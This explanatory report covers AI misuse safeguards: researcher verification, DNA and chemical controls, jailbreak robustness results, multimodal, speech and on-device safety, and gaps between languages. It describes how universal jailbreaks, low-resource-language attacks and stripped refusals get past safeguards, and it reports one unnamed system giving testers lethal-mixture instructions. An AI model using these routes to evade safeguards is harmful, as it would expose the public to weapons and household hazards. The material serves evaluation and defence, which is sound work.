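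Anthropic once limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on access to the stronger Mythos class. By November 2026, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology.

In the base-rate example, verifying users' identity and employment improves the odds that a request is legitimate. If the checks admitted mostly genuine researchers, a request that would look alarming from an anonymous account would usually have an innocent explanation, and the provider would know whom to ask about it. Verified users also have something to lose if they misuse the assistant.

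Identity doesn't reveal intent, though. The biodefence researcher whom investigators held responsible for the contaminated letters of 2001 would have passed any credential check. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) therefore borrows from banking, where firms verify customers when they open an account and then monitor their activity. Its first tier would establish a researcher's identity and make an institution answerable for them. Further tiers would screen the model's outputs and look for suspicious patterns over time. Both verification and monitoring are needed, because only monitoring can detect someone whose work gradually changes, and it can't establish who was responsible unless identities have been verified. The proposal relies on research institutions because they already vet staff and review the safety and ethics of their work.

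Relying on institutions keeps the system simple, but it leaves out people without one. A hobbyist, a small company in a poor country or a teacher whose school has never heard of such a programme may have a good reason to ask, and they are among the people least likely to have an expert nearby. Laboratories with confidential results may also not want a provider to keep their conversations for 30 days.

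Some scientists object to companies having this power at all. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of risky virus research, quotes a professor who worries that companies can decide which research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson has little sympathy, pointing out that in all five of Anthropic's cases the users had tried to hide their identity and get around the safeguards, which is not how conscientious researchers behave. He is right that concealment justified suspicion, but the professor's worry also applies to people who conceal nothing and have no regulator or court to appeal to when a classifier blocks them.

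### Controls on materials

A person who gets dangerous advice still has to obtain the means to use it. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a good reason to want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both.

DNA synthesis companies face base rates as unfavourable as an AI provider's, but their checks are much easier. An order takes days to fill, so a specialist has time to review it. The company knows the customer's name and delivery address, and the sequence is evidence of what the customer wants to make. A false alarm usually leads to a phone call rather than an interrupted experiment.

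The weakness of DNA screening is its incomplete coverage. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework tied screening to government research funding and did not bind every seller, and a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise it. In September 2026, Gounder still listed DNA screening and federal rules on risky research as gaps.

The European Union bars the public from buying certain chemicals used to make explosives above set concentrations without a licence, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. In the United States, by contrast, the programme for securing high-risk chemical facilities against terrorists lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

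A strong argument that such controls matter more than safeguards on models is that a DNA company's check applies whether the buyer learned the procedure from Claude, an open-weight model, a textbook or a colleague. Safeguards on a model protect only that model, and people can cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight one. The UK AI Security Institute says the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, which makes it steadily harder to ensure that every capable model has good defences. It values strong safeguards partly for the delay they create, an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can readily use it. On that view, governments should use the delay to strengthen controls elsewhere.

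Material controls have gaps that better enforcement won't close. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that biological threats can start from things abundant in nature. Screening DNA orders doesn't stop someone from taking a culture from the environment or a laboratory freezer. Many hazardous chemicals also have too many everyday uses to restrict. So the case for controlling materials is strongest where a project depends on something a person can't easily find or make.

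In household electrical work there is nothing to withhold, because the mains supply is already in the wall. The equivalent protection is a residual-current device (called a ground-fault circuit interrupter in the United States), which works whatever the assistant has said. It cuts the power in a fraction of a second when current leaks to earth, for example through a person. It doesn't protect someone who touches the live and neutral wires together if no current leaks to earth, so an assistant still has to tell people to switch off the supply and test the wire.

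## Do the safeguards hold for images, speech, long sessions and models on the user's own device?

Published tests only partly cover this question. Evaluators who test complete systems, with all the safeguards running, rarely report how those systems handle images or speech. Most tests that use images, speech or video cover only the model, without the classifiers that a product adds. A model that runs on the user's own phone may lack most of the safeguards.

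### How evaluators measure a safeguard

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses. When SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, according to OpenAI, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. Evaluators need both figures, because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests.

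The other 17.1 percent of harmful requests did not all get dangerous answers. SecureBio noted in its earlier test of Sol that answers other than refusals vary a lot in risk. In OpenAI's tests of Astra without its outside classifiers, 99.8 percent of responses to the most severe biology requests were safe, as were 97.0 percent of responses to dual-use requests. The two organisations used different questions and may disagree about what a model should refuse, so a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows who decided what the model should refuse.

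A refusal rate for single requests also understates the chance that a persistent person could get unsafe help. A model that withstands 99 percent of single attempts would withstand 100 independent attempts only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI therefore runs a stricter test in which an automated attacker makes many attempts, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than the company's earlier models.

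Evaluators also measure how long an expert working with the company's permission needs to find a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for many harmful requests. The time depends on who is testing and what they can see. OpenAI's outside testers learn which layer blocked them, and some of its own staff can read the model's reasoning, so both should find weaknesses faster than someone without that information.

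Finally, getting past a safeguard helps an attacker only if the answer is useful. A model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong instructions, or correct ones that a beginner can't follow. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its figures for how often models comply don't measure either problem. But it found that universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

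These tests don't measure whether a novice could use those answers, and the people who defeat the safeguards in them are specialists. The Active Site trial tested novices, but it gave them models without safety classifiers. No published study seems to test whether the same people can get past the safeguards and then use the answers in a lab.

### The Institute's results up to 2025

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested by late 2025. In a comparison of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

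The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison involves only two systems, and the Institute doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. It also found that basic, widely available methods still got past the safeguards of some very recent systems. The seven-hour result shows what a company can achieve if it tries, but it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

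More capable models are not reliably harder to misuse. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. It found almost no relation (R² = 0.097), with capability accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. In its view, robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into defences. The competition tested AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, so the result applies only loosely to a conversation at a workbench. Still, it gives no reason to expect that a model that is better at reading a scene will also be better protected.

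### Results from 2026

Most of the Institute's published work in 2026 concerns hacking ability and the behaviour of AI agents. It appears not to have repeated, on newer models, the comparison of 10 minutes and seven hours. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature from May, reports that the Institute's testers got hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

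FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, made a broader comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In July it ran the same attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
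|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 in its weakest domain, $58 for all domains |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and makes little effort. A skilled attacker could find about ten times as many jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so a result of "none found" reflects a limited search and is compatible with the Institute's finding that every system can be defeated. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak of OpenAI's Astra that met the company's severity criteria, but OpenAI still considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind.

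The best safeguards have evidently become hard to defeat, but this protects the public only partly, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. FAR.AI argues that security therefore depends on the least protected leading model an attacker can reach. A weakly defended model may still be good at biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored every virologist who took the Virology Capabilities Test. FAR.AI adds that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, which supports the Institute's view that the strength of a model's safeguards depends on how much effort its developer puts into them.

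### Chemical, electrical and household hazards

The Institute usually found safeguards much easier to defeat outside biology, even on the same model. It explains that companies often build extra monitoring for a single category of misuse, which leaves the others less protected. It adds that a category with few innocent uses is easier to block without refusing honest people. Even within one category, the Institute found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

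Some of the safeguards that companies built for biology also cover chemistry. OpenAI's misuse monitors for Astra cover biological and chemical risks together, along with cybersecurity. But household chemistry has far more innocent uses than work with viruses, so a strict filter would block people who want to clean a drain or treat a swimming pool. The Star reports that one AI system, which it doesn't name, eventually gave the Institute's testers a list of materials and step-by-step instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

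That result matters more than a similar failure in virology might. A novice who gets past a model's safeguards in virology still has to keep cells alive and carry out weeks of delicate work. Some hazardous work at home takes much less skill, so more of the protection depends on the model's refusal.

Stronger misuse safeguards would help little with electrical work, because the person most at risk is the one asking. That person needs an assistant that notices when the power is still on, which is a different ability from refusing requests and needs different tests.

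### When the picture makes harmless words dangerous

Suppose someone asks, "Can I stand on this to change the bulb?" If the camera shows a sturdy stepladder, the answer is yes, but if it shows an office chair on wheels, the assistant should warn them. The question and the chair are each harmless on their own, and only the combination is dangerous.

Researchers call the ability to tell these cases apart situational safety. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) introduced a test with 1,960 pairs, each combining an image with a question or instruction. The image shows a safe situation in half of the pairs and an unsafe one in the rest. When the situation is unsafe, the model should point out the risk instead of simply answering.

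Because of the equal split, a model must use the picture to score above 50 percent. A model that always answers yes would be right about the stepladder but wrong about the chair, and one that always warns would do the reverse.

The wording of a question can spoil such a test by giving away the hazard. If the user asks whether they can stand on "this wobbly chair", a model could give the right warning without using the picture. One of the test sets in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore designed so that the words don't reveal what is unsafe in the picture. Another, called SIUO, contains cases like the office chair, where the words and the picture are each harmless alone, so a classifier that reads only a transcript would find nothing wrong.

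It is hard to say how well the leading models of late 2026 would do. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests with images. But those tests use requests that OpenAI's policies forbid, so they measure whether the model refuses and don't show whether it would notice the chair.

The closest figures for real work come from LABSHIELD, the laboratory test in which GPT-5.2 underestimated about a third of the serious risks and Gemini 3 Pro nearly a quarter. These models are older. Overestimating risk is also a problem, because a model that treated every scene as dangerous would avoid underestimates, but its users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

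### Speech

Running text classifiers on a transcript of speech is convenient, but the transcript may contain wrong words and usually leaves out background sounds, such as a hissing valve. A model that processes the audio directly keeps more of this information, but its training to refuse unsafe typed requests may not carry over perfectly to spoken ones.

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's safeguards hold for speech by converting written requests into synthetic speech. GPT-4o responded safely to 95 percent of the written requests and 93 percent of the spoken ones. The drop was small, but it may be larger for someone shouting over an extractor fan, who is harder to understand than a clear synthetic voice.

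*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) tested two older open models and found that spoken requests did not consistently lead to worse answers than typed ones. Microsoft's Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken requests, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to typed ones, but neither difference was large. The subject of the request mattered more. The models refused requests involving drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations more often than those involving some other kinds of harm. This resembles the uneven protection that the Institute found in hosted systems.

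A speech model can also refuse too much. Someone about to replace a socket might rightly ask, "How do I kill the power in here?", but the word "kill" sounds alarming. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests nine speech models, including two from OpenAI, on harmless requests that sound harmful. It also measures how often they refuse harmful requests, and combines the two results in one score. This is better than counting refusals alone, and it is especially relevant to physical work, where a wrong refusal can withhold a safety instruction.

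Background sound can matter as much as the words. *MCBench* (2026) gives a model an image, an audio clip and a transcript of something a person said, and the model must decide whether the situation is safe. As in the stepladder example, each unsafe case has a safe counterpart. For instance, a question about leaving a pan on the hob should get a different answer if a smoke alarm is sounding. The test measures whether a model can combine these clues when told to judge the situation, but not whether it would warn a user who was talking about something else.

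In February 2026 the Institute announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, to study the security of voice systems. The Institute does not appear to have published how long jailbreaks take in spoken conversations.

### Video and long sessions

The best-known public safety test for video is *Video-SafetyBench* (2025), by Xuannan Liu and colleagues. It has 2,264 pairs, each made up of a short synthetic video and a written question. Some questions are openly harmful, while others sound harmless but are harmful in combination with the video. The harmless-sounding questions led to unsafe answers 67.2 percent of the time on average.

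That failure rate is high, but the models date from 2025 or earlier and were tested without a provider's other safeguards. They also received a finished clip and a question. In a live session, they would have to act before knowing how the scene ends, and often before anyone asked anything.

Long sessions create another problem because a danger may depend on something the assistant saw much earlier. For example, a user might pour a cleaning product into a bucket, put the bottle away and start scrubbing. Ten minutes later they hold up a second product and ask whether it removes limescale. It does, but the two products may be dangerous together. The assistant can warn them only if it still has a record of the first bottle.

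Live systems usually keep only recent video, so a record of earlier events may exist only if the assistant noted them in text. A classifier that sees only the same recent video could classify every moment correctly and still miss a danger, or a forbidden project, that develops over an hour.

Refusal training can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of its model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, which could make its safeguards less reliable. The lawsuit over Sam Nelson's death alleges something similar.

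OpenAI has since added a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra did significantly better than earlier models in OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals the user's intent. But these tests use conversations about a person's state of mind, and recognising a hazardous project from a series of workbenches seen on camera is quite a different task from recognising despair in messages.

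*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to camera-guided work because its conversations refer to an image and the risk develops over several turns. It scores models on how well they recognize danger and how helpful they are in safe conversations. In one comparison, the stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, recognized danger better with the image than in a text-only version. This is encouraging for hosted assistants but less reassuring for the much smaller models that fit on a phone.

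No public test appears to combine live video, speech and a long physical task with all of a provider's safeguards switched on. An evaluator could build one without dangerous material. To test warnings, actors could film ordinary repairs in two versions, one safe and one with a hazard that develops slowly, and play them to the assistant at normal speed. To test misuse safeguards, the provider could temporarily forbid something harmless, such as building a particular model aeroplane, and measure how far volunteers got before the system detected the attempt. The evaluator would record missed cases, false alarms and the delay before each warning.

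### What can run on a phone

A phone's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Developers often compress models by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte. A model with 4 billion parameters then needs about 2 gigabytes, which most recent phones have available. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, would need about 336 gigabytes.

Models small enough to run on a phone can already process more than text. Google's Gemma 3n, released in June 2025, accepts pictures, sound and video and needs only 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can still download it, so a phone in late 2026 can do at least this much, and newer models of the same size are probably better. This helps honest users because the assistant works in a cellar with no signal, and no video of their home has to leave the phone.

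Such models are worse than the best hosted ones at reading images, and the size of the gap depends on the task. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, a small open-weight model kept up with some hosted models on synthetic laboratory scenes, but models that might fit on a phone missed almost every hazard in real photographs unless they had extra training. For someone with no harmful intent, those missed hazards are a greater danger than the loss of any safeguard against misuse.

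The gap in laboratory knowledge between hosted and phone-sized models is harder to estimate, because the widely reported scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are all for hosted models such as Astra. A small model has less room to store specialised facts, so it would probably do worse on virology questions than at recognising everyday objects.

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a phone, so figures for open-weight models in general don't settle how far phone-sized models lag behind closed ones. The Institute's 2025 estimate put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed models, depending on the test. In 2026, the Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

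Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card has several times as much memory as a phone has available for a model. A model small enough to run on a phone is therefore probably more than a year behind the leading models, although this is a guess based on tests that have little to do with laboratory work. A phone can also send pictures to a larger open-weight model on a private computer, so users aren't limited to models that fit in the phone's memory.

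### Which safeguards disappear

An open-weight model on a phone keeps only the safeguards that are part of the model itself, and even those may not last.

| Safeguard | Model hosted by its developer | Open-weight model on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stays in place | Stays in place unless someone trains the model further |
| Refusal training | Stays in place | People can remove it cheaply |
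| Classifiers | The developer runs them | Optional, and the user can switch them off |
| Review of conversations | The developer can do it | Nobody sees the conversations |
| Account bans | Possible | There is no account |
| Repairs after release | Reach every user | Don't reach copies that people already have |

Filtering the training data looks the most promising of these. In October 2026, the Institute reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models and removed little else, but that further training might undo it. Those models don't hold conversations, so the result may not carry over to an assistant. Filtering also does little against household hazards, because a model needs information about which products are dangerous together to warn people about them.

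By contrast, a phone maker that builds a model into its operating system can keep the model locked, attach filters to it and replace it in an update. If conversations never leave the phone, users gain privacy, but the maker cannot review those conversations.

### Whether a short delay is worth having

If open-weight models eventually match today's hosted ones, safeguards on the hosted models can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The Institute considers the delay worthwhile because it gives defenders time to strengthen other controls, while honest users already benefit from the ability.

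Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of the value of a delay. They imply that an "AI Lab Coach" would add about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or tiny group. A six-month delay would avoid half of that, about 0.4 points. This is a one-time benefit, but a considerable one if an epidemic could kill millions of people.

The objection is that the delay before open-weight models catch up is too short to use. Four to eight months is less than the time Active Site's team needed to prepare, run and report one trial, and laws on DNA screening take even longer. The delay also seems to be shrinking, at least for cyber tasks. For some abilities it may already be over. GPT-5, the newest model in the Active Site trial, came out in August 2025, so on the Institute's estimate open-weight models would have caught up by about April 2026. That trial found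 only a modest benefit for novices, so the abilities that have spread so far may be limited. The remaining delay applies to the more accurate models of 2026.

The objection is strongest if governments wait for each new ability to appear before they respond. If they start earlier, even a few months can help them finish. Suppose better DNA screening, introduced during the six-month delay, prevented a fifth of the extra risk from then on. It would avoid 0.17 percentage points of risk every year, and within three years it would have avoided more risk than the delay itself.

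## Do instruction and safeguards work equally well in every language?

Instruction and safeguards work better in some languages than in others, although the differences seem smaller than in 2023. Assistants now answer in dozens of languages, but researchers test them mostly in English. Accurate instruction and resistance to misuse need separate tests, because a model can do well at one and badly at the other in the same language.

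### Where the differences come from

A language model learns largely from text, and far more text exists online in English than in Telugu or Yoruba. This shortage affects both what the model knows and how fast it responds. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov and colleagues found that the same passage could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. In a live camera assistant, extra tokens delay answers and reduce how much of the session the model can keep in context. Developers have reduced the number of extra tokens, and OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than its predecessor for a sample of Gujarati.

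Safety training is even more concentrated in English. Developers rarely do it in other languages, and then only in a handful of widely used ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the activity inside models that goes with a refusal in English. When the models were given harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10 percent of that activity remained in most cases. The researchers think the models represent the harmful idea but don't connect it with refusing.

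Multilingual classifiers have a similar weakness, because developers train them largely on machine translations of English examples. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable assistant can be easier to misuse if it can converse in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

Speech recognition adds errors before the assistant answers. Radford and colleagues (2022), who built OpenAI's Whisper system, estimated that its word error rate in a language halved with each 16-fold increase in training audio for that language. On that trend, a language with 256 times less audio would have four times the error rate. Accents also matter within a language. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on American English and found average error rates of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for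 white speakers. Current systems are better, but mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" can still lead the assistant to give the wrong advice.

One mistranslated word can reverse a safety instruction. Suppose someone is about to varnish a chair in a kitchen with a gas heater on. She shows the assistant the tin's French label and asks in her own language whether she can leave the heater on. The varnish is labelled "inflammable", which means that it catches fire easily. But the prefix looks like a negation, and if the model translates the word as "not flammable", it may tell her that the heater can stay on. A leading model is unlikely to make this mistake with French, but similar mistakes are more likely in languages that are less common in its training data. The user can't catch the error because she can't read the label.

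### How good the technical answers are

The longest record of how models perform across languages comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. OpenAI had professional translators put the test into 14 languages. According to its system cards, GPT-4o scored about 89 percent in English and 62 percent in Yoruba. Its successor o1 scored about 92 and 75 percent, and GPT-5 reached about 81 percent in Yoruba in 2025. The gap has narrowed, at least on multiple-choice questions.

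On harder questions, models still perform much better in some languages than in others. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models the same questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3 percent. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps too, but developers don't claim to have closed them. Anthropic states in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that output quality varies by language.

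Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether the model will answer in the right language. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an international exercise in which government institutes tested two AI agents in nine languages. One agent almost always replied in the language of the task. The other did so at most 98 percent of the time in any language, and only about half the time in Telugu. Language didn't cause all of the agents' mistakes, since they failed about 30 percent of harmless tasks even in English.

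Hospitals have tested machine translation of practical instructions, which are closer to what a live assistant gives. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira and colleagues asked native speakers to judge translated advice for patients. The translation kept the overall meaning 94 percent of the time in Spanish, 67.5 percent in Farsi and 55 percent in Armenian. One Armenian translation told the patient to take an anti-tank missile for pain, where the original had recommended ibuprofen. A patient would notice that error, but plausible ones, such as a wrong dose or a missing "not", are more dangerous. Today's language models translate much better than that system did, but the study shows how much worse the results in one language can be than an average across languages suggests.

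### Harmful answers and over-refusal

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which a widely used model's safeguards failed on under 1 percent of unsafe requests in English but on 79 percent in languages with little training text. The higher figure counts a request as a failure if any of several languages produced an unsafe answer, so it reflects an attacker who keeps trying different languages. Deng and colleagues later found that requests in such languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content, even when users weren't trying to get past the safeguards.

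*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller differences between languages in a 2025 government exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. People fluent in each of ten languages judged answers from two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English, and answers in English did worse on privacy than those in other languages.

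The models were weaker at resisting deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards than their average scores suggest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. In several languages, including Malay and Telugu, models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. The exercise is limited evidence about physical work, since it covered crime, privacy, copyright and attacks on the model, and the published results come from one run per language.

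The agent exercise found no consistent pattern. About 40 percent of results in English were safe, slightly more than in the other languages combined, but this held for only one of the two models. With 156 tasks per language, a two-point difference is about three tasks. The exercise tested fraud and leaks of private information, so it provides little evidence about laboratory or household hazards.

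Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested more models and found that English isn't always the safest language. The Stanford team gave 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models and collected 1.9 million answers. GPT and Claude models were generally less safe outside English, but 22 configurations were least safe in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali.

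A model might give fewer harmful answers in Bengali because it doesn't understand the requests or because it refuses more requests of every kind. The team checked the first explanation for Grok and found incomprehension in only 2.2 percent of cases, too few to explain the difference. The test can't rule out the second, because all its requests were harmful.

Raw failure rates also mix up several causes. The team therefore used a method from school testing to estimate separately how robust a model is, how hard a request is to refuse, how much difficulty the language adds, and how much more comes from the combination of that request and that language. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in this combined effect, although a few severe mistranslations caused extreme results. The largest combined effects clustered in physical harms, such as weapons, and in languages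 with less training text, so good results on privacy or copyright may not carry over to hazardous work.

There is less evidence on over-refusal. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers 12 South Asian languages and found that some models refuse too many harmless requests in less common scripts, while others miss unsafe answers. It reports that verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8 percent of prompts. If this means that all 12 verdicts had to match, the figure makes the models seem less consistent than they are. A model that gave its usual verdict 84 percent of the time, independently in each language, would give it in all 12 only about 12 percent of the time (0.84¹²). Even that model would give a different verdict in about one language in six, which users could reasonably object to.

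Developers of the leading hosted models seem to have closed most of the gap in major languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences in how often the model responded safely to harmful requests across seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. It also gives an overall over-refusal rate of 0.06 percent, but does not break it down by language. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and all seven languages have a great deal of text online.

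The gap between English and other widely used languages has probably narrowed, though no one has published results from the same test on successive models from 2023 to 2026. Recent evidence gives little reason to think the gap has closed for languages like Twi or Amharic. The question also remains open for dangerous biology and chemistry, because evaluators still test those abilities mostly in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

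### When the question comes with a picture

A few tests combine other languages with images. *MSTS* (2025) pairs photographs with questions such as "Should I do this?", where the danger is clear only from the two together, as with the office chair in the earlier example. The study translated 200 of these prompts into ten languages and tested two models on them. It counted an answer as "safe by accident" if it was harmless only because the model had failed to recognise the risk.

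| Percent of answers | MiniCPM-2.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, English | 3.0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, other languages | 7.5 | 0 |
| Safe by accident, English | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Safe by accident, other languages | 47.8 | 7.0 |

Hindi accounts for most of MiniCPM's extra unsafe answers, with a rate of 36.5 percent. The other nine languages average 4.3 percent, not far above English. The accidental results are more worrying for physical work, because an assistant that doesn't recognise a hazard may avoid saying anything harmful but won't warn the user. MiniCPM is a small open-weight model, the kind that might run on a phone without a connection, so the people most likely to depend on it in a remote workshop may also get the weakest warnings.

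Both models are now old. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to ten languages, with people checking the translations. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) adds photographs from Japanese settings and uses human graders, who give separate marks for recognising the picture and answering safely. The separate marks are useful because misreading a Japanese label and ignoring a danger need different fixes. *PM4Bench* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests general ability with the same questions in every language, so a model can't score higher in one language because its questions were easier.

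Researchers have studied speech less than text. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh et al., 2025) found that, under deliberate attack, safeguards failed considerably more often on non-English speech than on text. None of these tests uses live video or follows a person through a task.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions a model receives. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a prompting method that reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42 percent. At that rate, 10 unsafe answers in 100 would become about 6, so prompting can't replace better training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) provides more than a million checked prompts in 44 languages for such training. Its training set contains nothing derived from a test prompt, which makes it harder for a model to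 score well by having seen the questions.

Multilingual classifiers are the next option. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard a claimed 119, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. PolyGuard's developers reported a 5.5 percent improvement over earlier classifiers in their own tests. The number of languages a classifier covers doesn't show how well it works in each. If it was trained on machine translations, its training data may include no examples of how people in a region actually describe a hazard.

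A provider can instead translate everything into English and run its best English classifier. This avoids building a classifier for every language, but the classifier can't check any meaning that the translation loses. Suppose it catches 95 percent of harmful requests that are translated accurately and none that are garbled. At the hospital study's accuracy rates, it would catch about 89 percent of harmful requests in Spanish and 52 percent in Armenian. The Armenian figure is probably too low, since translation has improved and a garbled request can still contain alarming words.

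Translation also adds delay, which is a problem in a live session. Japanese puts the verb and its negation at the end of the sentence, so a system that translates too early can mistranslate "don't touch it" as "touch it". If the system waits for the end of the sentence, the check starts later than it would in English.

People who speak the language need to test all these remedies, because automated graders make mistakes too. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, the grading model disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of Telugu ones. These disagreement rates are as large as the safety differences the exercise was meant to measure. Disagreements often arose because the model accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful details. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15 to 41 percent, depending on the grading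 model and language.

Human testing is slow and expensive. The first exercise required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and most languages still had few reviewers. For the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues report translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and a test could fail if a name was translated in the task but not in the tool. For tests of dangerous biology, the Frontier Model Forum says that each language needs people who are both fluent and expert in the science, that export rules may limit who can see the questions, and that every extra translator or translation service could leak them. It suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard for the rest. That is a realistic use of scarce experts, but for ordinary accidents developers should also give priority to languages whose speakers have few other sources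 of safety advice.

The Forum also points out that evaluators often can't tell whether a failure outside English comes from the model or the classifier. They can find out by testing the model alone and then the complete product. Otherwise, a company might spend months retraining the model when the classifier was at fault.

### Instruction in a person's own language

For an honest user, even imperfect help in their own language may be much safer than instructions they can't read. Divi and colleagues compared reports of adverse events at six hospitals in *Language Proficiency and Adverse Events in US Hospitals* (2007). About 49 percent of the incidents involving patients with limited English caused physical harm, versus about 30 percent for English speakers. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but communication errors were also more common among patients with limited English.

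Training research weakly supports the same idea. In New Jersey, Williams and colleagues (2010) followed Latino construction labourers who took a one-day safety class in Spanish, taught by fellow workers. Those who replied a few months later reported using some protective equipment more often. Only about a fifth replied, and the study had no group that took the class in English, so it can't separate the effect of the language from that of the teaching.

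The alternative to an AI translator is often a relative or colleague, who also makes mistakes. Flores and colleagues (2012) studied visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments and judged that 22 percent of untrained interpreters' errors could have affected the child's care, compared with 12 percent of professionals' errors. Workshops rarely have a professional interpreter. An assistant can be useful without matching one, but it should show the original wording of a warning beside its translation so that someone else can check it.

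Better instruction in more languages could also help people with bad intentions, and the physical trials don't show how much. Active Site's trial required English, so it provides no evidence about novices working in other languages. AI could help these novices less than it helps English speakers, because its answers are worse in their languages, or more, because they have fewer online tutorials and videos to learn from. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends measuring what people can find by searching in each language before judging what AI adds. The comparison group would also need ordinary machine translation, since a determined novice can already use it to read English pages.
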